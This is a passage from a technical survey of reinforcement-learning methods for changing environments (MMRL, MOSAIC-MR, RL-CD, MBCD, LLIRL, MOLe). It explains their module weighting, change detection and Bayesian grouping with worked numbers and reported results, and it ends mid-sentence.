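Here $e_i$ is the prediction error of module $i$, $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise, and $P(i)$ is the probability of module $i$ before the latest observation. With equal priors, the formula is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It is also Bayes' rule, so the weights resemble the belief over hidden modes, except that the agent has to learn the predictors as it goes.

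The agent uses the same weights for acting and for learning. It predicts the next state by taking the weighted average of the modules' predictions, and it acts by taking the weighted average of their controllers' actions. When it updates a module, it scales the errors of the module's predictor and controller by the module's weight, so each module learns mostly from the data it already predicts well.

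In the invented walker example, a knee reading of 0.5 made weak motors 73% probable. If the controller for healthy motors would send a command of 0.3 and the one for weak motors 0.6, MMRL sends 0.27 × 0.3 + 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.52. Further readings move the command towards 0.6.

Weighting each module's learning by how well it predicts creates a feedback loop. A module that predicts one kind of data slightly better than the others learns more from that data and improves further. If the agent trained only the best predictor from the start, the modules' random initial values would determine which module learned which kind of data. Doya and colleagues therefore begin with a large $\sigma$, which makes the weights nearly equal, and tie it to the average prediction error so that it shrinks as the predictors improve. With errors of 0.3 and 0.1, a $\sigma$ of 2 gives the better module 50.2% of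 the weight, and a $\sigma$ of 0.2 gives it 73%.

The prior $P(i)$ keeps noise from making the weights jump around. MMRL sets it proportional to the module's previous weight raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so evidence from $k$ steps ago counts only $\alpha^k$ as much as current evidence. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and every reading from a weak motor multiplies the odds by 2.7, as 0.5 does. The accumulated log-odds can never exceed 5, however long the motors stay weak. If a technician repairs them and the readings turn equally strongly the other way, the log-odds go from 5 to 3, 1.4, 0.1 and −0.9, so the healthy module has the larger weight after four steps. Like CUSUM's reset at zero, this discounting limits how long old evidence can delay the response to a change.

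Doya and colleagues first tested MMRL on a hunting game. A hunter on a 7-by-7 grid with wrap-around edges chases prey that moves diagonally in one of four directions, drawn at random for each trial. The hunter can see where the prey is but not which way it will go. Each of four modules specialised in one direction, and the number of steps per catch came close to the theoretical minimum. A rival method chose its modules by how well their value estimates agreed with the rewards, and it did no better than plain Q-learning with a single table. This is probably because the expected returns for the four directions barely differ when the prey is far away, whereas the prey's movement reveals its direction at every step.

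In the continuous test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to rock the pendulum back and forth to build momentum. Each module had a linear model of the motion and a quadratic model of the reward, which together allow a standard calculation of the best controller. Doya and colleagues chose simple models because a flexible network might learn the whole task and leave nothing for the other modules. When two modules were trained on a single unchanging pendulum, one learned to push it away from the bottom and the other to balance it at the top.

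Four modules then learned to swing up a pendulum whose length and mass changed. For the first 50 trials it had length 1 and mass 1, and in a typical run two modules specialized in the bottom of the swing and two in the top. After that, this pendulum alternated from trial to trial with one of length 10 and mass 0.2. Near the bottom, gravity gives the short pendulum ten times the angular acceleration at the same angle, so one linear model cannot describe both. At first, both modules in each pair adapted to every change, and the agent failed with the long pendulum and got worse with the short one. After about 80 trials, the modules in each pair began to specialize, one for each pendulum, and the agent learned to swing up both. This happened in six of the 10 runs. In the other four, three modules had specialized in the same part of the swing, but these runs reached the same division after 150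 trials of alternation.

In MMRL, a single regime can need more than one module. Two pendulums needed four modules because each pendulum behaves differently at the top and at the bottom. The designer had to supply enough modules in advance.

### When the goal changes but the physics does not

MMRL weights its modules by how well they predict the state. A new reward function with the same dynamics does not affect their accuracy, so the weights do not change. Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues, including two of MMRL's designers, Doya and Kawato, raised this objection in *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments* (2012). Their example is a robot that plays both tennis and squash and has to cope with different rackets as well as different rules.

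Their remedy, MOSAIC-MR, splits the module into three independent sets: reward predictors, state predictors and controllers. Each set has its own responsibility signal. The agent weights the reward predictors by their errors on the reward and the state predictors by their errors on the state. It weights the controllers by their temporal-difference (TD) error, which in its usual form is

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

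The temporal-difference error is the difference between the value $V$ that a controller's value function gave the last state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The error is small when the controller's values suit the current goal and physics.

MOSAIC-MR uses value errors, the signal that had failed in the hunting game, but reduces their noise by computing the TD error from the predicted reward and the predicted motion. It also counts how often each controller has worked together with each reward predictor and state predictor, and uses the counts as a prior. When the agent recognises wind and a left-hand target, it therefore starts out favouring the controller that usually handles that combination.

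Sugimoto and colleagues tested the idea on a pendulum that should lean left or right, with or without a downward wind. This makes four regimes, two for each kind of physics. The agent met all four in turn for 60 blocks of 100 trials, then only the two windless regimes for 20 blocks, then only the two windy ones for 20. These are the final cumulative rewards, averaged over 10 runs:

| Regime | MOSAIC-MR | MMRL | One controller, no modules |
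|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left, no wind | 7.37 | −2.82 | 2.66 |
| Lean right, no wind | 7.34 | 6.38 | 1.13 |
| Lean left, wind | 5.72 | −1.30 | −0.56 |
| Lean right, wind | 5.99 | −0.43 | −0.80 |

MMRL separated the windy regimes from the windless ones fairly well, but it used one module for both goals in the windless pair. That module learned to lean right well but left poorly, and MMRL's average over those two regimes was no better than that of the agent with no modules. MOSAIC-MR settled on one controller per regime after about 19 blocks, or 1,900 trials. It also kept its skill in the windy regimes after 20 blocks without them, with its reward there falling from 3.25 to 3.15 for the left target and from 4.07 to 3.86 for the right.

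MOSAIC-MR kept its advantage over MMRL in a second experiment, where the hidden goal belonged to a partner. The partner pushed the same pendulum with a weak motor and switched its target whenever its accumulated effort reached a limit. MOSAIC-MR earned between 4.7 and 7.3 in the four regimes, and MMRL between 1.1 and 5.4.

The comparison somewhat favours MOSAIC-MR. Sugimoto and colleagues trained the reward and state predictors on random movements before the controllers began to learn, so the agent already had working models of every regime. They concede that MOSAIC-MR's extra flexibility could be a handicap if everything had to be learned at once from scratch, because it has more to learn than MMRL. They suggest starting with MMRL and using its models to initialise MOSAIC-MR.

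### Adding a model when none fits

Both methods need the designer to fix the number of modules in advance. RL-CD (reinforcement learning with context detection) instead starts with one model and adds others as needed to fit the data. Da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*. It works in environments with finite sets of states and actions. Each "partial model" is a table of estimated transition probabilities $\hat T_m$ and average rewards, with a policy learned from it.

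After every step the agent gives every model a quality score. The part of the score for transitions compares the predicted probabilities with the state that actually followed:

$$e^T_m = 1 - \sum_{\kappa} \left(\mathbb{1}[\kappa = s'] - \hat T_m(\kappa \mid s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\kappa = s']$ is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. The score is 1 for a certain and correct prediction and −1 for a certain and wrong one. A model that gave a 95% chance to one state when another, supposedly impossible one occurred would score about −0.9. A similar score $e^R_m$ covers the reward, and the two combine into

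$$e_m = c_m(s,a)\left(\Omega\, e^R_m + (1-\Omega)\, e^T_m\right).$$

The constant $\Omega$ sets the weight of the reward in the score. Including the reward lets RL-CD detect the kind of change that MMRL misses. The confidence $c_m(s,a)$ rises from 0 to 1 as the model gathers experience of action $a$ in state $s$, so predictions about rarely seen state-action pairs have little effect on the model's score.

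One score is too noisy to act on, so the agent keeps a running trace for each model,

$$E_m \leftarrow E_m + \rho\,(e_m - E_m),$$

in which the rate $\rho$ sets how quickly new scores replace old ones. It acts on the model with the highest trace, and only that model learns from the new data. If every trace falls below a minimum $E_{\min}$, the agent creates a new model and starts learning from scratch.

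Suppose the only model has a trace of 0.8 when the environment changes, and it scores −0.9 at every step afterwards. With a rate of 0.1, the trace after $n$ steps is $-0.9 + 1.7 \times 0.9^n$, which is −0.09 after seven steps and −0.17 after eight. If the agent creates a new model when the trace falls below −0.1, it does so after eight steps. With a rate of 0.05, it takes 15 steps. The lower rate makes a chance run of low scores less likely to produce a needless model, but it nearly doubles the delay.

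The minimum also has to work when an old regime returns. Suppose the agent holds two models, scores both at every step, and has a trace of 0.8 for the active one and −0.9 for the other. When the other regime returns, one trace falls as the other rises. They cross near −0.05, just above the minimum, and the agent switches correctly after seven steps. If noise had kept the good model's scores at 0.6, the traces would cross near −0.15. Both would then be below the minimum at once, and the agent would create a duplicate of a model it already had. A lower minimum avoids this but delays the response to new regimes.

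The confidence weight can also make the agent miss a change. If the change takes the agent into situations that none of its models has seen, every score is close to 0, so the traces drift towards 0 and never reach −0.1. The agent then keeps updating the old model with data from the new regime.

In one of the two experiments, an agent on a grid had to catch a ball that changed how it moved. In the other, agents controlled traffic lights under changing traffic, with noisy observations. RL-CD did better than two standard algorithms, Q-learning and prioritised sweeping (which learns a single model and concentrates its updates where the estimates have changed most). It also had advantages over methods designed for changing environments. Da Silva and colleagues built on the assumptions of Choi and colleagues' hidden-mode model, including that regimes change rarely. If changes came every few steps,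 no trace would have time to settle.

Later researchers criticized RL-CD's score, its parameters and the way it packages its models. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, replaced the trace rule with sequential statistical tests, the family that includes CUSUM. Their version has fewer parameters, which are easier to interpret and tune. It did better than existing methods on several problems but, like RL-CD, works only with discrete states.

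Sugimoto and colleagues criticized RL-CD for bundling one reward predictor, one state predictor and one controller into each model, which forces the agent to store every combination separately. To cover the combinations of four reward predictors and four state predictors in their pendulum task, RL-CD needed 16 bundles. It could then tell the four regimes apart, but it still earned less reward than MOSAIC-MR. The pendulum moves differently at the top and the bottom, so the best-fitting bundle, and with it the controller, changed in mid-swing. No controller stayed active long enough to learn the value of a whole swing. With only four bundles, RL-CD did much better on one target than on the other.

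### Neural models and a test for the unknown

RL-CD's tables can't handle continuous values such as a robot's joint angles. Alegre and colleagues' MBCD algorithm also keeps a growing library of models, but it replaces the tables with neural networks and the traces with CUSUM statistics.

Each regime in the library has an ensemble of five networks. Given the current state and action, every network predicts a mean and a variance for each part of the next state and for the reward. The ensemble's mean is the average of the five means, and its variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means. If all five networks predict a knee speed of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ensemble's standard deviation is also 0.2, and a reading of 0.4 is two standard deviations from the mean. If they instead predict 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, each still with a standard deviation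 of 0.2, the ensemble's standard deviation rises to 0.35 and the same reading is only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. The networks typically disagree in situations with little data, so the ensemble, like the confidence weight in RL-CD, gives less weight to prediction errors there.

At every step, the agent updates a CUSUM statistic for each stored model $k$, using the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability under model $k$ to its probability under the active model. When one of these statistics exceeds the threshold $h$, the agent switches to that model and resets all the statistics to zero.

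A regime that the agent has never met has no model to put into the ratio. Alegre and colleagues use a stand-in: a normal distribution with the active model's variances, centred $\delta$ standard deviations away from the value just observed. The designer chooses $\delta$ as the smallest shift worth detecting. Because the two distributions have the same variances, the ratio reduces to

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2 - d\,\delta^2\right),$$

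where $d$ is the number of predicted quantities and $z_i$ is the active model's error in quantity $i$, measured in standard deviations. The evidence for a new regime grows only while the average squared error is above $\delta^2$.

For the half-cheetah, $d$ is 18 (17 state variables and the reward) and $\delta$ is 2, so the statistic rises only when the squared errors add up to more than 72. A correct model's squared errors add up to about 18, which gives an average increment of −27 per step and keeps the statistic at zero. If all 18 quantities shift by two standard deviations, the squared errors add up to about 90 and the statistic rises by 9 per step. It reaches the threshold of 100 that Alegre and colleagues use after about 12 steps. If the library already contains the right model, that model's statistic rises by 36 per step and the agent switches after 3 steps.

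By the same arithmetic, a fault that affects only one of the 18 quantities has to shift it by more than 7.3 standard deviations before the evidence for a new regime starts to grow. A shift of two standard deviations would trigger a switch to a stored model after about 50 steps, but it would never lead the agent to create one. A fault that spreads evenly over all the quantities has to shift each by more than 1.7 standard deviations. A mild headwind may well shift them by less, which would explain why MBCD assigned the wind to the default regime. The choice of $\delta$ therefore determines how different an environment must be before the agent stores a new model for it. Methods that use a Chinese restaurant process make that decision with an explicit probability, using a prior that favours large existing groups and always leaves some probability for a new one.

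### How the policies learn and return

Each regime in MBCD's library also has its own policy and replay buffer of real transitions. The policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Real transitions are scarce, so MBCD also generates simulated ones with the environment model, an approach called Dyna. Every 250 steps, it retrains the active ensemble on that regime's buffer. It then draws 100,000 states from the buffer, uses the policy to choose an action in each, and uses the ensemble to predict the next step. The policy trains on both the simulated and the real transitions. Because each simulated sequence is only one step long, prediction errors don't build up.

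When the agent detects a switch, it discards all the simulated transitions, since they describe the physics of the previous regime. If the statistic for a stored model triggered the detection, the agent restores that regime's ensemble, buffer and policy as it left them and continues learning from there. If the statistic for a new regime triggered it, the agent creates a new ensemble and an empty buffer but copies the policy from the previous regime. The walker with weakened motors therefore starts with its healthy gait and changes it while learning the physics from scratch. Starting the model afresh loses some return, and Yang compares that loss with the alternative of keeping the model and discarding old data.

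Detection alone cannot make an agent good at a regime on its first visit. Alegre and colleagues focus on delay because of its effect on regret, here the reward the agent loses by following the old policy for $\Delta$ steps after a change. A shorter delay means less regret, so a minimum-delay detector should be best. But they compare two agents that both have the right policy for the new regime ready and differ only in when they start using it, as happens when a familiar regime returns. In a new regime, the agent can take a dozen steps to detect the change and tens of thousands to learn a good policy.

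### What MBCD achieved in continuous control

In the main experiment, the half-cheetah earns more reward the closer it runs to a target speed and the less force it uses. Its environment changed in three ways: a wind blew against it, a joint was reversed or disabled, or the target speed was reset to a value between 1.5 and 2.5. The two baselines, SAC and MBPO, each learned a single policy for all of these conditions. MBPO adds one environment model to SAC, so it works like MBCD without the library.

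During the first visits to new regimes, MBCD did not clearly outperform MBPO, and the returns of both dropped when the regime changed. MBCD did better after about 160,000 steps, when conditions similar to the earlier ones recurred. It recognised them within a few steps, reused the stored policy and performed close to the best possible level, while MBPO and SAC suffered from negative transfer and forgetting. SAC did not reach a reasonable return in any regime because it needs more data than a single regime provided.

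After an initial training period, Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on much faster changes, with a new regime every 25 steps. Its total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that had the best policy for every regime and knew when each change happened. This may be possible because the library is already full, so the agent only needs to choose among stored models, which by the arithmetic above can take as few as three of the 25 steps.

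MBCD was also compared with two meta-learning methods, which train on many sample regimes beforehand so that their models can adjust quickly to the next one. GrBAL adjusts its model with a few gradient steps, and ReBAL uses the memory of a recurrent network. Each method trained for 60,000 steps, and then a random joint failed every 100 steps. MBCD earned more reward on average, but its results varied more from run to run. A version of MBCD that planned each action with the environment model, as GrBAL and ReBAL do, did worse than the version with stored policies. Part of MBCD's lead may therefore come from using trained policies instead of planning.

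In a simpler task, the agent moves a particle through a two-dimensional maze whose walls or hidden goal change. The agent predicts only three quantities here, and Alegre and colleagues raised the threshold to 1,000. MBCD's return stayed high and roughly constant across the changes. When they introduced mazes unlike any in the training set, MBCD adapted after a short time, while the meta-learning methods did badly. Most of these experiments used 20 random seeds, but the long half-cheetah run and the corresponding maze run used seven.

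*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) later tested MBCD on the same simulated half-cheetah under the default regime, a joint fault, wind and a new speed, with 40,000 steps in each and five seeds. MBCD again gave similar regimes the same label, and this time the sharing lowered its return, whereas Alegre and colleagues had found no significant long-run loss from merging the wind with the default regime. The two results are hard to compare because Dick and colleagues ran MBCD without its simulated transitions to make the comparison between methods fair, which removes much of what makes it learn quickly. They also point out that training the ensembles takes a lot of computation. Using them takes more computation as the library grows. With four stored regimes, the agent runs 20 networks at every step just to decide which regime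 it is in.

Gradual change is a more basic problem for a library of fixed regimes. In *Game-theoretic policy optimization for non-stationary environments characterized by abrupt changes and drifts*, Colombo (2022) let the half-cheetah run normally for 30,000 steps, then steadily weakened two motors in its back leg until they stopped working. MBCD's return kept falling as the motors weakened, and it did the same when the target speed drifted.

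Colombo's own version, Game-MBCD, gives each regime two environment models. One learns from all the regime's data and is used only to recognize the regime. The other learns only from the most recent data and generates the simulated steps for the policy. Game-MBCD followed both drifts without a drop in return, but so did a baseline that trains a single model on recent data and has no library. The recent data therefore helped against drift, while the library added little until a regime came back.

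### Which guarantees survive learned models

CUSUM's bound on false alarms and its minimum worst-case delay both assume that the agent knows the distributions before and after the change. MBCD estimates these distributions from data with neural networks, and Alegre and colleagues do not prove that the guarantees still hold. As a safeguard, MBCD has a warm-up period that lasts until the five networks of a new ensemble agree closely enough. This is sensible, but the networks can agree and still be wrong.

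The false alarm bound depends heavily on the predicted variances. If the half-cheetah's ensemble predicts every mean correctly but the real noise has twice the predicted standard deviation, the squared errors add up to 72 on average, which leaves the test for a new regime with no margin. If the real noise is 2.5 times the prediction, the statistic gains about 20 per step and raises a false alarm after five steps in an unchanged environment. The threshold of 100 corresponds to a nominal rate of about one false alarm in $10^{43}$ steps, but that rate assumes the predicted distributions are correct, and the robot's real rate depends on how good the networks are. The high threshold is still useful because it lets the detector tolerate a few large errors.

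The false alarm bound does not cover MBCD's test for a new regime, even when the active model is perfect. Its proof requires the likelihood ratio to average 1 while nothing changes, which in turn requires the numerator to be a probability distribution. MBCD's stand-in for the new regime moves with each observation to stay $\delta$ standard deviations away, so it assigns the same density to every possible outcome, which no probability distribution can do. With accurate variances, false alarms would still be extremely rare because the statistic falls by an average of 27 per step, but this is due to the size of $\delta$, not the theorem.

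The proof that the delay does not depend on the number of variables is similarly limited. It covers a shift between two known normal distributions, as when MBCD compares two accurate stored models. In the test for a new regime, each extra variable that the change does not affect raises the required squared error by $\delta^2$ but adds only 1 to the actual squared error on average. Adding sensors to a robot can therefore make MBCD slower to recognise a new kind of fault, unless the fault also shows up in the new readings.

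## How can environments be grouped when their number is unknown?

RL-CD and MBCD add an environment model when a score or a CUSUM statistic crosses a threshold that the designer set in advance. A Bayesian alternative is to treat "none of the stored models" as one more hypothesis. The agent gives it a probability before seeing any data and updates that probability like the others, so it can compare a new group directly with each existing one. A group is a set of encounters with the environment that one model fits well enough, so it may contain a single regime or several similar ones.

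### The Chinese restaurant process

The usual choice of prior is the Chinese restaurant process. Its name comes from an imaginary restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to a constant called the concentration. The customers stand for encounters with the environment and the tables for groups. If the agent has already sorted $t-1$ encounters into groups, and group $l$ contains $n_l$ of them, then

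$$P(\text{group } l) = \frac{n_l}{t-1+\zeta}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\zeta}{t-1+\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is the concentration. The probability of a new group shrinks with experience. With a concentration of 1, the prior expects about 4.5 groups among the first 50 encounters and 6.8 among the first 500. Doubling the concentration raises the first figure to about 7.

This rule describes only how encounters are likely to fall into groups. A Dirichlet process mixture model adds a model for each group and a distribution over the parameters of new groups. The posterior probability of a group is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability its model assigns to the new data.

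Suppose a robot has been in ten environments and put six in group 1, three in group 2 and one in group 3. It then collects data in an eleventh. The concentration parameter is 1, and the likelihoods in this example are invented.

| Group | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/11 | 0.001 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 3/11 | 0.02 | 51.7% |
| 3 | 1/11 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| New | 1/11 | 0.05 | 43.1% |

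A new group explains the data 2.5 times as well as group 2, but group 2 has three times the prior probability, so its posterior probability is slightly higher. An agent that must pick one group would pick group 2, but it would create a new group if the concentration were above 1.2.

More data would also change the decision, because each independent observation multiplies the likelihood ratio while the prior odds stay the same. A second batch of data just like the first would raise the probability of a new group to 67%. The prior therefore decides the outcome only when the likelihoods are close.

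A group with no data has no trained model, so it is less obvious how to compute its likelihood. *Scalable Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that, in the exact theory, the likelihood term requires integrating over any unknown parameters.

The agent calculates how likely a reading is under a new group by averaging over every regime it considers possible. For example, the walker's model for healthy motors predicts a knee speed of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new group might predict a speed centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.54, including noise. A reading of 0.8 is about 2.9 times as likely under the healthy model, because the new group spreads its probability over many outcomes. A reading of 1.3 is about 3.6 times as likely under the new group.

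Nobody can compute this average exactly for a neural network with thousands of weights. Each method below replaces it with something simpler, and the replacement largely determines when the agent adds a group.

### LLIRL: grouping one period at a time

*Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Chen and Dong, 2021) applies this prior to an agent that meets a long sequence of environments. Each environment stays fixed for a period, and the next may differ in its dynamics, its reward function, or both. The paper's algorithm, LLIRL, keeps two sets of neural network weights for each group of environments. The policy parameters $\theta^{(l)}$ determine how the agent acts, and the environment parameters $\vartheta^{(l)}$ are the weights of a model that predicts the reward, the next state, or both from the state and action.

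At the start of a period, the agent creates a candidate group with fresh parameters. It then acts uniformly at random for a few episodes and measures how well each model, including the candidate, predicts what happened. The likelihood is a product of normal distributions:

$$p_{\vartheta}(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=h}^{H}\mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\; g_{\vartheta}(x_i),\; \sigma^2\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a short window of the latest $h$ states and actions ($h = 4$ in the navigation experiments), $y_i$ contains the matching rewards or next states, $g_\vartheta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma^2$ is a fixed variance, and $H$ is the length of the episode. Wang and colleagues use windows because single transitions can be very noisy.

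The formula treats the windows as independent, but neighbouring windows share three of their four transitions, so it counts most transitions four times. This is roughly equivalent to raising every likelihood to the fourth power, which would raise the probability of a new group in the worked example from 43% to 93%. A larger $\sigma^2$ would offset the effect, so $\sigma^2$ influences the number of groups as much as the concentration does.

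The agent multiplies each likelihood by the Chinese restaurant prior and adds the candidate to the library only if its posterior is higher than that of every existing group. It then refines the models by expectation maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step recalculates the posterior probability of each group. The maximisation step moves each model's parameters in the direction that makes the data more likely, in proportion to that probability:

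$$\vartheta^{(l)} \leftarrow \vartheta^{(l)} + \beta\, P(\vartheta^{(l)}\mid X,Y)\,\nabla_{\vartheta^{(l)}} \log p_{\vartheta^{(l)}}(Y\mid X),$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. The 2021 paper prints this update with a minus sign, which would make the models fit worse. Since the stated aim is to maximise the expected log-likelihood, the sign should be plus, as it is in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (Wang, Chen and Dong, 2022), a later version of the method.

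In the worked example, the agent rejects the candidate group and divides the probability among the three existing groups. Group 2's model takes about 91% of a full learning step and group 1's about 9%. Group 2 then fits the data better, which raises its probability in the next round. The loop stops when the parameters stop changing.

Finally, the agent picks the group whose updated model gives the data the highest likelihood, without using the prior. It loads that group's policy, trains it in the current environment until it converges, and puts it back in the library. A new group can start from a copy of an existing policy, which Wang and colleagues found may work better than random weights. The library stores network weights but no past transitions, so its size depends on the number of groups, not on how long the agent has been running.

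If the concentration parameter is zero, the agent keeps one group and always continues from its latest policy, while if it is infinite, the agent creates a new group for every period and never reuses anything. Values in between produce behavior between these extremes.

### What LLIRL achieved

Wang and colleagues changed the environment 50 times in each task. In the navigation tasks, a point agent moves to a goal inside a unit square where three circular puddles block its way. Each change moves the goal, the puddles, or both. In the other tasks, simulated robots run at a target speed that changes at random.

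The experiments compared LLIRL with four baselines. One kept adapting a single policy. Another started each period from a "robust" policy trained on many sample environments. A third did the same with a recurrent network, which can infer the current environment from recent observations. The last used MAML, a meta-learning method that trains initial weights so that they can adapt to a new task in a few learning steps. All four continued to train after each change. The table gives the average return over all training iterations, so an agent that learns faster scores higher even if all the agents end up equally good.

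| Task | Groups | LLIRL | MAML | Recurrent | Robust | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, goal moves | 6 | −11.36 | −20.31 | −31.56 | −24.26 | −33.82 |
| Navigation, puddles move | 4 | −22.46 | −29.17 | −31.41 | −32.64 | −33.98 |
| Navigation, both move | 5 | −15.63 | −22.21 | −30.49 | −25.69 | −32.07 |
| Hopper | 4 | 62.17 | 6.37 | 22.39 | 30.85 | 11.19 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −16.28 | −28.23 | −34.13 | −34.23 | −37.70 |
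| Ant | 4 | 79.02 | 63.81 | 51.46 | 8.70 | 57.78 |

LLIRL outperformed the baselines in every task, mainly because it started each period with a suitable policy. When the goal moved, it came close to its best return in 20 iterations, while the baselines took more than 100. In the half-cheetah task, it reached a return of −20 in 13 seconds of computation, while every baseline took more than 260 seconds.

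Wang and colleagues also varied the settings of the prior and the learning loop to produce different numbers of groups:

| Groups | Goal moves | Puddles move | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −33.82 | −33.98 | −32.07 |
| 2 | −16.71 | −27.07 | −21.65 |
| 3 | −13.65 | −26.82 | −19.05 |
| 4 | −12.70 | −22.46 | −18.29 |
| 5 | −11.73 | −26.95 | −15.63 |
| 6 | −11.36 | −26.77 | −15.88 |

When the goal moved, adding a second group gave about three quarters of the improvement that six groups gave. When the puddles moved, four groups did much better than three or five, which looks more like luck in how the groups formed than a sign that four is the best number.

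The first table contains the best results from the second. The agent didn't need the number of groups in advance, but someone chose the settings that produced a good number for each task. LLIRL still beat every baseline in all three navigation tasks with only two groups, so this doesn't overturn the comparison. But instead of choosing the number of groups, users of the method have to choose a few constants that affect it less directly.

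When the goal moved, the agent created its six groups in periods 1, 2, 3, 5, 16 and 32, and usually grouped nearby goals together. A goal can be anywhere in the square, so the boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary.

### What LLIRL leaves out

LLIRL runs its inference only once, at the start of each period, so the agent couldn't respond to a motor that failed halfway through. The experimenter decides when periods start, which makes this *known start* on the scale introduced earlier, although Wang and colleagues describe LLIRL as needing no outside signal of a change.

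The random policy that collects the data is another limitation. It works for a point moving in a square, which can reach almost anywhere, but a walker acting randomly falls over almost at once. The agent would then have to identify the regime from data about falling.

The robot tasks avoid this difficulty because only the target speed changes, not the physics, and the environment models predict only the reward. The half-cheetah's reward is minus the difference between its speed and the target. If it stands still, it receives −1.5 at every step when the target is 1.5 and −0.5 when the target is 0.5, so it can identify the target without running. These experiments show that retrieving a suitable policy speeds up learning, but they don't test whether LLIRL can recognise changed dynamics in a robot. The dynamics changed only in the experiment with puddles.

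The most questionable step is the decision to add a group. The exact theory averages over all possible regimes, but LLIRL uses the fit of one untrained network. Suppose this network predicts rewards near zero, as networks with small initial weights often do, and the library has one group, for a target speed of 0.5. For a cheetah standing still, the stored model predicts a reward of −0.5. If the next target is 0.2, the actual reward is −0.2, which is closer to the untrained network's prediction. If the target is 2.0, the reward is −2.0, which is closer to the stored model's prediction. Ignoring the prior, the agent would create a new group for the similar environment and put the very different one in the old group. The groups that formed in the experiments were sensible, but the rule doesn't reliably measure how new an environment is.

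The 2022 version replaces the untrained network with one pretrained on samples from many tasks. It also drops the separate environment model, so the agent instead judges a group by the temporal-difference errors of its Q-values, much as MOSAIC-MR weights its controllers.

Over 50 navigation tasks, the pretrained version of LLIRL earned an average return of −1.23. The best baseline, progressive neural networks, earned −15.47 even though the experimenters told it when each task began and which one it was. On the hopper, the returns were 0.05 and −2.62. Wang and colleagues also tested grouping and pretraining separately and found that grouping helped more. They attribute this to the pretrained network mattering only when a new group starts. Unlike the original LLIRL, this version needs sample tasks before it begins.

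### MOLe: inference at every step

An earlier method, MOLe, does not divide experience into periods. Introduced by Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018) in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, it uses the same prior and the same two learning steps but runs them once at every time step. Its customers are individual time steps, so a group of 400 customers contains 400 time steps of experience. The regime can change in the middle of a run, which puts MOLe at the *any step* level.

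In MOLe, each group is a neural network that predicts the next state. At every step, the agent calculates each network's likelihood on the last 16 transitions, multiplies it by the prior, and trains all the networks in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It then plans with the network that fits best, without storing any policies. It samples 1,000 random 10-step action sequences, predicts the reward of each with that network, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

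A candidate network starts from weights that MAML trained in advance on varied conditions. The agent adapts it on 16 nearby transitions and tests it on a different 16, so the candidate can't score well by memorising its test data. It represents an unknown regime better than LLIRL's untrained network does, because a few examples are enough to turn it into a reasonable model.

The prior has little influence here. The half-cheetah's state has 21 numbers, so a window of 16 transitions provides 336 predictions to check. If the concentration is 1, as in the experiments, and the first 499 steps all belong to one group, the prior odds against a new group are 499 to 1. A new group overcomes these odds if its squared errors, measured in units of the assumed variance, average only 0.04 lower per prediction than the existing group's. The number of groups therefore depends mostly on the assumed variance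 and the quality of the pretrained weights.

The window also affects the delay. Eight steps after a change, half of the window still comes from the old regime. If the old and new steps provide about equally strong evidence, the agent will switch at roughly that point.

Nagabandi and colleagues compared MOLe with four alternatives. One always adapted the pretrained weights to the latest data and then discarded the result, as GrBAL does. Another kept adapting the same weights without ever resetting them. The other two used models trained without meta-learning, one fixed and one updated at every step.

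The first test put the half-cheetah on hills and basins steeper than any it had trained on. Both ordinary models did poorly, and the three methods with pretrained weights performed about equally well. MOLe kept a single group throughout, even though a person would probably call uphill and downhill different conditions. One set of weights adapted easily to both, so a second set would not have helped.

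Results were different for motor faults. In training, the commands to one randomly chosen motor were reversed or rescaled. The tests used more severe faults, such as reversing all the motors at once. Continuous adaptation did well when a fault lasted for the whole run, but when faults alternated, it overfitted to the latest one and forgot the others. When normal operation and a crippled leg alternated every 500 steps, MOLe told the two conditions apart and recognised each one when it returned.

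The harm from forgetting was clearest with a six-legged crawler. In a run that included walking straight, turning and a crippled leg, continuous adaptation performed within 10% of MOLe during the first 500 steps, which were normal walking. During the last 500 steps, also normal walking, its performance was 200% lower. MOLe improved each time a condition came back.

In these tests, a library helped when conditions alternated and differed greatly, but it added little when one adaptable model was enough. The tests relied on 24,000 to 36,000 simulated steps of pretraining, with faults related to those tested. The chosen network also plans the next action, which affects the next data, so a wrong choice can produce misleading evidence.

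### A preference for staying in the same regime

The Chinese restaurant process suits separate encounters better than consecutive steps, because the probability it gives to a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the order in which their members occur. It gives a thousand steps with healthy motors followed by a thousand with weak ones the same probability as two thousand steps that alternate between healthy and weak motors.

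Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, corrected this with a prior that depends on the previous step. If the last step belonged to regime $j$, then

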